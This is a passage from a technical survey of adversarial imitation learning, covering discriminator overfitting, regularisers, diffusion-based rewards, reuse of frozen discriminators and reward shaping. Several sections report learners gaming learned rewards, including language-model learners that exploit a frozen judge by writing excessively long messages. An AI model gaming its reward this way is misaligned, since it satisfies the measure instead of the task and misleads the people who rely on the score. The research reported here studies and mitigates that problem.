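Differences between the expert's body and the learner's can affect how they move. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, consider demonstrations that the learner physically can't reproduce. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal 8 metres away. In half of the 20 demonstrations, the expert moved faster than the learner could, so a discriminator could recognise many of the expert's movements by their speed, even though the task didn't require that speed. A version of GAIL that uses only states reached the goal in 15% of trials.

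One method gives each demonstrated movement a weight between 0 and 1 in the discriminator's loss. It trains a second network to reconstruct the learner's own movements, and gives a low weight to any demonstrated movement that this network reconstructs badly. This assumes that movements unlike the learner's experience are infeasible, which is often wrong early in training, when the learner has tried very little, so the method relaxes its threshold as training proceeds. Success rose to 90% with this method.

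### Visual rewards in 2025 and 2026

Training a large model on varied images and text may not be enough to teach it to ignore lighting and camera angle. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot recordings. The leading general-purpose models still had large gaps in accuracy, which varied across robot bodies and scenes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score robot behaviour did best overall. Irrelevant features can also affect policies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) examines robots that may choose a task based on the camera view rather than the instruction.

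*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent visual reward models tend to memorise the appearance of their training images. Its alternative, FLORA, replaces the discriminator with a short program that a language model writes from five demonstrations. For each type of task, a person or an object detector first marks the regions that matter, such as the gripper, the object and the target. FLORA tracks points in those regions and bases the reward on their relative positions. In three tests on a real robot arm, the same reward worked without retraining after changes in position, viewpoint or object. The background can affect this reward only by disturbing the tracking, but the reward misses anything important outside the marked regions.

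## Do regularisation and other architectures help a discriminator generalise?

Regularisation favours simpler or smoother functions, while changing the architecture changes which functions the network can represent or learn easily. Both can reduce memorisation, but how good the discriminator's output is in unvisited states still depends on whether a simple or smooth function suits the task.

### Limiting how steeply the output changes

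A function is Lipschitz with constant k if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than k × d. The memorising discriminator D_mem is not Lipschitz for any k, because its output drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the input leaves a recorded pair. If a discriminator D has constant 1 and outputs 1 at a recorded pair, it outputs at least 0.9 everywhere within a distance of 0.1 from that pair. New expert data close to the old data therefore also gets a high score.

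The gradient penalty encourages such a limit through the loss. At each update, the algorithm takes an expert pair and a learner pair, picks a random point x̂ on the straight line between them, and adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ × (‖∇h(x̂)‖ − k)²

Here ‖∇h‖ is the slope of the logit in its steepest direction, k is a target slope, usually 0 or 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions use the slope of D instead.

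Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network. Each layer's weight matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the algorithm divides the matrix by that factor. Three layers with factors of 4, 3 and 2 could together stretch distances 24-fold, but after the division they can't stretch them at all. With the usual activation functions, this limit holds everywhere, including in unvisited states, whereas the gradient penalty acts only at sampled points.

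In the corridor, a slope limit can make the reward more useful, but it doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the goal. One discriminator that fitted the first round had a logit of 5 × (cell − 2). A limit of 1 could flatten this to cell − 2. D is then 0.12 at cell 0 and 0.27 at cell 1, instead of almost zero at both, so the learner gets a useful reward for stepping towards the goal. But an agent that starts in cell 8 still stays there, because waiting earns 30 under the logit reward and walking to the goal earns 23. The limit also allows a logit that has the same values in cells 0 to 6 but falls to 3 in cell 7 and 2 in cell 8. With that logit the agent walks to the goal, but the slope limit gives no reason to choose it over cell − 2.

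The effect of the limit also depends on how distance is measured. In camera images, a brighter background changes thousands of pixels, while a lifted block may change only a few. A slope limit on the pixels then lets the discriminator's output change more in response to the background than to the block.

Dropout and weight decay come from supervised learning. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's inputs or internal units to zero at each training step. If dropout zeroes half of the hopper's 14 input numbers, the network can't rely on one exact decimal to recognise a recorded pair. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. Both tend to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, but neither sets an explicit limit on that sensitivity.

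### Allowing for a learner that sometimes succeeds

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that GAIL's discriminator overfits largely because it is trained to label everything the learner does as non-expert, even when the learner completes the task perfectly. They instead treat the expert's data as successes and the learner's data as an unlabelled mixture, in which a share η are successes and the rest failures.

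The loss needs an estimate of how badly the discriminator does on the failures alone, although nobody has marked which ones they are. To get it, the algorithm first computes the loss as if all the learner's data were failures. It then subtracts the part that comes from successes, which it estimates by treating the expert's data as failures and multiplying the resulting loss by η:

η × E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_learner[−log(1 − D)] − η × E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

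E means an average over the data, and β is zero or a small positive number. The true loss on failures can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign of overfitting. The maximum removes any benefit from lowering the estimate further.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the discriminator uses gripper colour to give every expert image 0.9 and every learner image 0.1. The estimate is 0.11 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −1.05, which the loss doesn't reward. If the discriminator instead gives 0.9 to half of the learner's images, the estimate is 1.20 − 1.15 = 0.05, which the loss allows. The loss therefore discourages perfect separation, but it doesn't determine which half of the learner's images should score highly. Xu and Denil say this depends on the classifier's tendencies.

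The ideal discriminator under this loss is still a density ratio. The same point-by-point calculation as for GAIL gives D* = ηρ_E/ρ_π wherever the learner's occupancy is at least η times the expert's. The table shows D* for successful behaviour, assuming the learner's successes look exactly like the expert's.

| Share of the learner's behaviour that is successful | GAIL's ideal D | Positive-unlabelled ideal D, η = 0.5 |
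|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When η is correct, the discriminator gives successes a score of 1 and failures a score of 0, as a judge of the task would. This advantage disappears as the learner improves, unless η rises too. Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise but keep it fixed in their experiments.

In tests of the method on simulated robots, the discriminator saw only images. At lifting an object, the learner performed almost as well as the expert and better than a version of GAIL that used heavy image augmentation. At stacking blocks, it performed much better than GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance.

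They also tested the discriminator itself on the lifting task, using held-out expert and failed trajectories. GAIL's discriminator recognised the training demonstrations throughout, but recognised fewer and fewer of the new expert trajectories as training went on. With η = 0.5, the positive-unlabelled version classified 100% of both the demonstrations and the new expert trajectories as successes. Both discriminators rejected nearly all the failures, so the improvement didn't come from calling everything a success. However, the failures may have been easy to spot, and a discriminator can pass this test even if it can't rank partial successes.

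The result also depends on η. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. At η = 0.5, it ended up classifying about half of the learner's stored data as successful, the share the researchers had assumed.

### Which regulariser trains the best learner?

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, training more than 500,000 agents across ten tasks with 11 demonstration trajectories per task. Five tasks involved simulated walking or running bodies, and five involved a robot hand that opened a door, hammered a nail or turned a pen. The researchers compared the five regularisers above and two others. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner data with blended labels, and an entropy bonus favours outputs close to 0.5.

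The researchers chose dozens of settings at random for each agent, then compared the regularisers by the 95th percentile of their scores. The score was the learner's true return, averaged over ten evaluations during training, so faster learning also raised it. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind, which surprised the researchers because they had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. The best settings were unusually strong. Dropout worked best when it removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the internal units, and the best weight decay was far above the values common in supervised learning.

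In a follow-up experiment, the researchers fixed the other settings at good values and trained 30 agents for each regulariser and task. On the four easiest tasks (the hopper, the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot), learners performed excellently without a regulariser. Regularisation mattered more for the humanoid and the robot hand.

A discriminator with a low learning rate may not need much explicit regularisation. Without explicit regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The same was true with the entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss, which change only the loss. Results with the other regularisers were much less sensitive to the learning rate. Comparing regularisers at a single learning rate can therefore give a misleading ranking.

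Discriminators needed more regularisation with human demonstrations than with those from trained programs, and smaller discriminators also worked better with human demonstrations. The positive-unlabelled loss did best on both human tasks. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can more easily overfit to people's idiosyncrasies. However, the human operators also decided when to stop, while every learner episode lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. A loss that discourages perfect separation could help with this mismatch, but two tasks are too few to tell.

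Because the study scored the learner, its ranking shows which regularisers make a co-trained discriminator more useful, but not which make it more accurate in new states. A regulariser could raise the return by slowing the discriminator down, or by giving the learner smoother rewards near the states it already visits. The same limitation applies to most work on regularisers, including a smaller experiment on the strength of the gradient penalty.

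In that experiment, part of *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu and colleagues trained GAIL on three simulated locomotion tasks with λ set to 0, 0.1, 1 or 10. The learner did better with 0.1 or 1 than with 0 or 10. This fits their theory that a discriminator class can be too rich or too poor, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer candidate functions. But they ran each setting only three times, and a moderate penalty may also help by making training steadier. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that a penalty strength of 1 worked best overall.

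### Is a slope limit indispensable?

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) makes the stronger claim that off-policy adversarial imitation, in which the learner reuses stored experience from its earlier versions, can't perform well unless the reward's slope is limited.

In their explanation, an overfitted discriminator gives high rewards only in narrow peaks around the demonstrations. An off-policy learner typically trains a second network to estimate the total future reward of each action. This network learns partly from its own earlier estimates, so a peak in the reward can create a peak in the estimates and spread to other estimates. The policy then shifts towards those peaks. Methods that add up the rewards of a whole episode are less vulnerable, because a single peak is only a small part of the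 total.

The experiments support this account. Without a gradient penalty, the off-policy learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped only slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the learner's reward remained far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, it came close to the expert's. The penalty made little difference on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum.

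When Blondé and colleagues switched to on-policy training, which uses only fresh experience, they no longer needed the penalty. The half-cheetah and the four-legged robot reached their best performance sooner without it, but the humanoid did best with it.

These findings seem to contradict those of Orsini and colleagues, who also used mostly off-policy algorithms and got excellent results without a regulariser on four of the same bodies. The results also differ for spectral normalisation, which came first in one study and barely helped in the other. An important difference in design is that Blondé and colleagues kept one configuration fixed and switched regularisers on and off, so their result shows what happens when the other settings aren't adjusted to suit. Orsini and colleagues varied those settings too and looked at the best runs, so an unregularised discriminator could be paired with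 a very low learning rate.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also restrict slopes indirectly. For example, dropout at 75% cuts each layer's Lipschitz constant to a quarter. This is a reasonable answer for those two methods, but it doesn't explain the good results without any explicit regulariser. "Indispensable" is therefore too strong as a general claim, and Blondé and colleagues themselves limit it to their own computational setting. Their advice to use a gradient penalty still seems sensible for someone who can't run a large search over settings.

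Researchers still use these regularisers. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues compared their new reward formula with GAIL's under weight decay, an entropy bonus and spectral normalisation.

### Scoring behaviour by its denoising error

Another approach replaces the discriminator's architecture with a diffusion model, the kind of denoising network that SMP uses as a frozen reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, keep such a model in the adversarial loop. They add random noise ε to a state-action pair, ask the network to predict the noise, and convert the squared error of its prediction ε̂ into a score:

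D(s, a) = exp(−‖ε − ε̂‖²)

An error of 0.1 gives D = 0.90, an error of 0.69 gives 0.5, and an error of 3 gives 0.05. Training uses GAIL's usual loss, which lowers the error on expert pairs and raises it on learner pairs. The reward is an average over several noise levels, typically ten.

Wang and colleagues argue that a diffusion model can learn the expert's distribution, which an ordinary classifier doesn't, and so can recognise expert behaviour missing from the demonstrations. This is plausible, but the loss still only trains the network to separate two sets of data, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the expert.

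They trained the discriminator on 4 expert trajectories and tested it on 36 others, which contained 36,000 state-action pairs in total. They counted a pair as recognised if D was at least 0.5. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task | GAIL | DiffAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Half-cheetah | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Four-legged robot | 81.7% | 98.8% |

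On the four-legged robot, GAIL's discriminator rejected about 6,600 of the expert's pairs and DiffAIL's rejected about 430. But the test contains no learner data or failures, so a network that always outputs 1 would score 100% on every task. Some of DiffAIL's advantage could therefore come from giving higher scores to everything. Xu and Denil's test is stronger in this respect because it also included failed trajectories.

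All 40 trajectories for each task came from one trained policy. Wang and colleagues note that the new pairs may therefore closely resemble the training pairs, which would also explain GAIL's fairly high scores. The test uses fresh samples from the same expert, so it gives no evidence about states that this expert never visits.

The two columns are also hard to compare. Each discriminator trained against its own learner, so the correct outputs could differ even for the same expert pair. Wang and colleagues also tuned a gradient penalty for DiffAIL, so the diffusion architecture may not account for the whole improvement.

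A second check compared the total reward from each discriminator with the learner's true return. Across the four tasks, the correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00 for DiffAIL, and 0.97, 0.54, −0.89 and 0.92 for GAIL. An always-1 discriminator couldn't pass this check, because its rewards wouldn't vary with the quality of the behaviour. But the check covers only behaviour that the learners produced. As in *RILe*, a negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a co-trained discriminator is faulty.

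With a single demonstration, DiffAIL's two-legged walker reached a return of about 6,292, compared with 1,943 for GAIL and 6,717 for the expert. On the half-cheetah and the four-legged robot, DiffAIL's learner exceeded the expert's return by about a fifth, which is good for the task but means the learner wasn't reproducing the expert's behaviour exactly.

### Comparing two denoising errors

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that DiffAIL measures only how well a pair fits the expert's data. Their method, DRAIL, gives the diffusion model an extra input that says whether to treat the pair as the expert's or the learner's. It computes the denoising error both ways and compares them:

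D(s, a) = sigmoid(error with the learner label − error with the expert label)

The logit is the difference between the two errors, so it plays the same role as the log density ratio in GAIL. The change could matter in unfamiliar states. Suppose a pair resembles neither agent's data, and its error is 2.0 with the expert label and 2.5 with the learner label. DiffAIL's formula turns an error of 2.0 into a score of 0.14, while DRAIL's gives the pair 0.62. A pair that fits the expert's data badly can still get a high score from DRAIL if it fits the learner's data even worse.

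DRAIL nevertheless did better than DiffAIL on five of six tasks. One of these was FetchPush, in which a robot arm pushes a block to a target. Lai and colleagues varied the starting conditions and targets in this task up to twice as much as in the demonstrations. With the most variation, DRAIL's learner succeeded in over 95% of trials. Diffusion Policy, a cloning method that uses a diffusion model to choose actions, succeeded in about 79%. DiffAIL averaged 41%, but its results varied widely because some runs failed completely.

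This is better evidence about new situations than a test on the expert's usual trajectories, but it still measures the policy rather than the discriminator. The policy network may have generalised to new positions even where the discriminator's scores were poor. Testing the discriminator separately would require freezing it, then either checking its scores or training a new policy on them.

Lai and colleagues looked at the discriminator directly in a toy problem with one number for the state and one for the action. The expert's actions followed a broken sine wave. GAIL's discriminator gave high scores only in a narrow band around the demonstrations, while DRAIL's scores fell gradually with distance, which gives a learner more guidance on how to return to the expert's behaviour. But the toy problem has no goal other than copying the curve, so it can't show whether the scores would match a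 task's true reward.

Later work has adopted both designs. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to a humanoid robot by scoring changes of state instead of state-action pairs. *SD2AIL* (2025) keeps DiffAIL's single error but averages the score over noise levels before computing the reward, and adds synthetic demonstrations to the expert data.

*Stack more levels* (November 2026) used DRAIL to make agents play Mario more like people. The researchers selected 50 human trajectories for each of three playing styles and held out 95 others for evaluation. They added DRAIL's reward to each agent's original training reward, such as one for collecting coins, and chose the weight on DRAIL's reward by how often the agent's actions matched people's. Since the original reward already defines the agent's goal, the discriminator only has to supply the human style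 of play.

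## Can a finished discriminator train a new policy from scratch?

The mildest way to reuse a discriminator is to freeze it at the end of adversarial training and use it as the reward for a newly initialised policy, with the same environment, task and expert. This often fails, and McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call such cases relearning failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They studied rewards learned from human preferences rather than from a discriminator, and found that a reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one.

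### Why the last discriminator may be a poor reward

If training succeeds completely, an ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere the learner and the expert go. Its logit is zero there, so a new policy gets the same reward in all of those states. Real training stops a little short of this. If the expert visits a state-action pair 5% more often than the learner, the ideal logit is about 0.05. An estimation error of 0.1 would be twice as large, and a new policy would mostly be maximising errors.

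Even an exact density ratio can mislead a new policy. Take a robot whose speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, around an average of 2 for the expert and 1.9 for the learner. The ideal logit is

h = 10 × speed − 19.5

This logit is 0.5 at the expert's average speed and 10.5 at speed 3, so a new policy rewarded with it learns to run as fast as it can. Co-training would correct this. If the learner overshot to an average of 2.1, the ideal logit would become 20.5 − 10 × speed, which rewards slowing down. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding higher speed, because its output depends on how the expert differed from the last learner it was trained against.

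The discriminator also loses what it learned about behaviour that the learner has since abandoned, and an untrained policy starts with this kind of behaviour. Fu and colleagues, who write that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, keep samples from the previous 20 iterations in the training data. They say this mitigates the problem somewhat, but in a long run the data no longer includes the earliest mistakes.

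*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators!* describes the same problem in networks that outline objects in images. Once the outlines look real, training the discriminator amounts to showing it real examples with half of them labelled fake. The paper's remedy is to keep showing it deliberately damaged outlines, labelled fake, until training ends.

Finally, the loss does not constrain the discriminator in states that neither agent visited, such as cells 7 and 8 of the corridor. Diwan and colleagues point out that a discriminator learns to separate the expert's data from the learner's, not from everything else. A new policy is likely to reach unvisited states, first because it explores at random and later because it searches for high scores.

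### Measuring a discriminator's faults

Diwan and colleagues looked for these faults in AMP, the motion-imitation method, on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. They trained the policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating it but kept training the discriminator. The rewards varied widely between runs of the unchanged policy. They varied less when the policy had trained longer, which fits the researchers' explanation that a policy early in training often strays into regions where the discriminator's output is arbitrary. But the runs may also have differed, and the researchers did not report the same test on a fixed reward.

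To measure smoothness, they added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's movements and recorded the discriminator's output. The average output fell with distance from the expert's data, as it should, but the spread at any given distance was large compared with the average. They interpret this spread as non-smoothness, but a smooth function can also produce it. The straight-line logit above gives 10.5 at speed 3 and −9.5 at speed 1, although both speeds are one unit from the expert's average. The test does show that distance from the expert's data is a poor guide to the reward.

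The third experiment stopped training the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates. Its slope and its scores for the policy's movements both fell to almost zero. This suggests that training a discriminator to completion against one learner isn't enough to produce a useful reward. However, full training on this task took 60 million interactions, so none of the three experiments examined the discriminator of a finished run.

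### What happens when a new policy trains on it

Sapora and colleagues tested this directly by training new policies on the final reward from their GAIL baseline, in the same environment. The baseline used a gradient penalty, a falling learning rate and a discriminator that saw only states. It learned from 100 expert trajectories per robot, far more than GAIL usually needs. The new policy for the four-legged robot ended with a negative return. The new policies for the hopper, the two-legged walker and the humanoid stopped improving before they reached the expert's level.

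A language model can learn to exploit a frozen discriminator. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues described earlier, the discriminator trained for two epochs on the outputs of a single fixed learner and was then frozen. The learner trained against it was writing excessively long responses after about 300 steps.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports a faster case. The learner imitates the human side of conversations with a chatbot, and a smaller network, the judge, scores how natural it sounds. With the judge held fixed, the learner maximised its reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The paper's remedy is to retrain the judge every few steps on the learner's new conversations.

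Both discriminators had trained on a narrow range of learner behaviour before they were frozen. A discriminator from the end of a full adversarial run would have trained on many more of the learner's exploits, so it might be harder to fool, but neither result settles this. Both learners also started from capable language models, and a policy that starts from random weights would produce behaviour even less like the discriminator's training data.

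A frozen discriminator can still work when the new policy has little room to exploit it. *ASE* (2022), a method for animating simulated characters, first trains a low-level policy to perform many natural movements, with a discriminator as judge. A second policy then learns new tasks by choosing among those movements. Its reward is

w_G × task reward − w_S × log(1 − D)

where w_G and w_S are fixed weights and D is the frozen discriminator. The paper reports that the discriminator's term improves the quality of the motion, while noting that earlier work had found policies exploiting fixed discriminators. Two features of the design probably help. The new policy can act only through movements that the low-level policy already knows, and the task reward defines the goal.

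Whether a finished discriminator can train a new policy also depends on the type of label it predicts. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a discriminator predicts a label from the agent's trajectory, and the agent's reward depends on how well it does so. A discriminator from a finished run trained a new policy better than one that was still learning, because the unfinished discriminator made the reward noisy. The trajectory gives evidence about the label in that setting, so a finished discriminator's predictions can stay correct for another policy. In imitation learning, however, the label identifies which agent acted, so the correct probability changes when the learner changes.

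A reward that trains a good new policy can still fail if training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty hand-written reward with human feedback, then trains new policies on the result. These policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the original.

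### Stored data, restarts and averages

Sapora and colleagues made three changes to keep the final reward usable. They trained the discriminator on the stored trajectories of all past learners. They trained five learners with five discriminators in parallel and used the average of the discriminators' outputs as the reward. They also occasionally restarted a learner from random weights, less often as training went on, so that the discriminator kept training on the poor behaviour of an untrained learner.

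The table shows the correlation between the final reward and the true reward in states the learner visited. A value of 1 would be a perfect linear match. The full method also includes a penalty on large weights.

| Method | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with a larger network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Baseline with stored trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
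| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without stored trajectories | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Restarts helped most. With five learners, restarts alone raised the correlation almost to the full method's level. Stored trajectories also helped, but less. The larger network did not help, so a lack of capacity probably didn't cause the failure. The changes interact in ways the paper doesn't explain. With five learners, for example, the full method without restarts did worse than the baseline with stored trajectories alone. The figures for one learner are uncertain, with standard errors of around 0.1.

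The retraining runs give more direct evidence of how the reward behaves outside the learner's own states, which a correlation on those states can't show. Given enough training, new policies trained on the reward learned with the changes did significantly better than those trained on the baseline's reward, though they still learned slowly on the two-legged walker and the four-legged robot.

To speed this up, Sapora and colleagues added a shaping term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves the best policy unchanged. In each round, they tried 64 random variations of Φ, trained a policy with each for the first part of a normal run, and shifted Φ towards the variations that made policies learn fastest. After 300 rounds, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and the humanoid. On the four-legged robot, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the baseline's reward.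 The search takes 19,200 partial training runs, so it makes sense only where simulation takes little compute.

Averaging discriminators saved at different times can fail to preserve what the earlier ones had learned, even if it takes less work than other methods. The speed example shows why. The table lists the ideal logits against a learner averaging 1.9 and one averaging 2.1, followed by two ways to combine them.

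| Speed | Against the slower learner | Against the faster learner | Average of the two logits | One discriminator trained on both learners' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 | −18.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 | −8.8 |

The average logit is the same at every speed, so a new policy can't learn anything from it. A single discriminator trained on both learners' data gives its highest reward at the expert's average speed. Averaging the probabilities instead of the logits keeps a weak peak of 0.62 at speed 2, which falls to 0.50 far away on either side.

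Sapora and colleagues' experiments don't test this kind of averaging, because their five discriminators trained in parallel. Using five learners instead of one raised the correlation only from −0.02 to 0.14 in the baseline, but from 0.41 to 0.67 in the full method. Part of the full method's gain may come from the wider range of behaviour that five learners produce.

Recent work on language models also stores old data, mainly to keep the current training run stable. Ma and colleagues mixed stored responses into the discriminator's batches, which produced a better learner in all 24 combinations of two models, three judges and four test sets, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. These 24 results are not independent, because the combinations share prompts. The store held 4,096 comparisons, enough for only the latest 16 of 748 training steps. That may be enough to stabilise the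 reward, but a new policy would need a reward that still covers the earliest mistakes.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise stores examples from earlier iterations to make training more stable. It also adds extra discriminator updates and caps the size of each reward for the same reason.

### Rewards that don't depend on the learner

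Another remedy is to fit the reward to the expert's data alone and freeze it before any policy starts to learn. Diwan and colleagues do this in NEAR. They add random noise to the expert's recorded movements at 50 strengths, from barely noticeable to very large. They then train a network to compute an energy function whose slope points from each noisy movement back towards the original. This energy is the reward, with its sign chosen so that higher values mean closer to the expert.

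In the speed example, the ideal energy for noise with a standard deviation of 1 is −(speed − 2)²/2.02, up to a constant. It peaks at the expert's average speed whatever the learner does, so this reward doesn't flatten as the learner improves. No later update can erase what the network has learned. The heavy noise also gives the network training data far from the demonstrations, so its output is smooth and well defined over the range the noise covers.

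Every policy in the NEAR experiments started untrained and learned from a frozen network, so the results already described are evidence that such a reward can train a new policy. Although NEAR's reward was steadier than AMP's, its results were less consistent. On five of the six motions, the error varied more across five runs with NEAR than with AMP. For running, the standard deviation was 0.17 with NEAR and 0.01 with AMP.

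NEAR's reward isn't completely fixed either, because the algorithm switches to a lower noise level as the policy improves and back if the policy gets worse. The policy's return often dropped at these switches. Keeping one noise level throughout worked just as well for walking and running, with average errors of 0.49 and 0.62, compared with 0.51 and 0.62 with switching. On a balancing pose, the error was 1.38 without switching and 0.94 with it, although the runs varied a lot.

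SMP's frozen diffusion model is the same general kind of reward, and *ExpertGen* (2026) applies it to short sequences of robot actions.

A fixed reward can still be wrong in unfamiliar states. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) learn a reward from how often the expert goes on to visit the features of a state and action. The network tends to overestimate the reward for unfamiliar behaviour, so they also train it to give lower rewards to slightly altered copies of the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this works only near the demonstrations. Further away, the reward may still be too high, so they consider it better suited to learning from a fixed dataset than to training a policy that explores. Freezing such a reward keeps it consistent but also preserves any errors, which a new policy could then find.

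### Does a discriminator have to be reusable?

Many researchers never intend to reuse the discriminator. Chirra and colleagues distinguish their narrower aim, training good imitation policies stably, from that of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the expert's reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a discriminator only as a safeguard during training. Its policy plays chords along with a live musician and can exploit its main reward, so a discriminator trained alongside it adds a reward for output that resembles real music. The paper notes that this changing reward destabilises training, so the discriminator at first gets only one update for every five policy updates.

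The results of Diwan and colleagues support this view more than their criticism of discriminators might suggest. AMP performed about as well as NEAR despite the faults they measured. They call the reason an open question, and suggest that the constant change in the discriminator's inputs may limit the effect of these faults.

An engineer who later wants a second policy for the same task can rerun the adversarial training if the demonstrations are still available. This takes more computation but avoids the problems of a frozen reward. Ma and colleagues got better results by keeping a short store of old responses, which suggests that some protection against forgetting is worthwhile even when retraining.

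The argument no longer applies when the discriminator has to judge a new policy without further updates, for example because the recordings are private or someone else will do the training. In that case, the changes made by Sapora and colleagues have the most direct evidence, since they compared new policies trained on the reward with and without those changes. Restarts and a full history of past learners are also simple to add, but they have to be in place during the original training, because an engineer with only the final weights can't recover what the discriminator has forgotten.

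## When does the learned reward survive a change in how the environment works?

When a policy is trained on a frozen discriminator in the original environment, its actions still have the same effects. If a robot loses the use of a leg, or someone moves a wall in a maze, the task stays the same but the actions that accomplish it change, so copying the expert no longer works. Inverse reinforcement learning could get round this by inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour. A correct reward would still describe the task, so a new policy could maximise it under the new dynamics.

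Many rewards explain the same behaviour, but they can favour different behaviours once the dynamics change. Constant rewards are the extreme case, because they make every behaviour equally good. Reward shaping produces a larger family, which is more troublesome because shaped rewards favour the expert's behaviour in the original environment.

### When shaping does harm

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the central result about shaping in 1999. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

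r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a long episode the added terms are

−Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) − γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) − … = −Φ(s_0)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the start state's potential remains. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reached.

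A discriminator that takes only the state and action as input can't see s′. But in a deterministic environment each action in each state has one outcome, T(s, a), and the network can store the shaping term under the action:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

In the original environment, the two formulas give identical rewards. If an action starts to lead somewhere else, the second formula still bases the reward on where the action used to lead.

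Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B the agent can only return to S, with a reward of +1 from A and −1 from B. The best policy is to take action a every time. Shaping the reward with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B moves the whole reward onto the choice at S. The table shows what happens when a and b swap effects.

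| Step | True reward | Shaped, using the actual next state | Shaped, stored by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap: a leads to A | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Before the swap: b leads to B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| After the swap: a leads to B | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| After the swap: b leads to A | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 | 0 |

After the swap, an agent trained on the last column keeps choosing a and loses 1 on every round trip, while an agent trained on the middle column correctly switches to b. So the failure to transfer comes from absorbing the shaping into a function of state and action, not from the shaping itself.

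### Why AIRL's unrestricted reward is a shaped one

AIRL, Fu and colleagues' method, uses the discriminator D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), where only f is learned. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π, so the logit reward is f − log π. Averaged over the learner's actions, −log π is the policy's entropy, which acts as a bonus for acting randomly. The learner therefore maximises f plus this bonus, so f acts as the reward. Unlike D, f stays informative once the learner matches the expert, because it then equals log π_E(a|s).

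To see what kind of reward log π_E is, suppose that the expert also maximises a reward plus an entropy bonus. Let V(s) be the best total it can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the total it can expect after taking action a there, with later bonuses included in both. Such an expert chooses actions with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The difference Q − V is called the advantage. For a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state,

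f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

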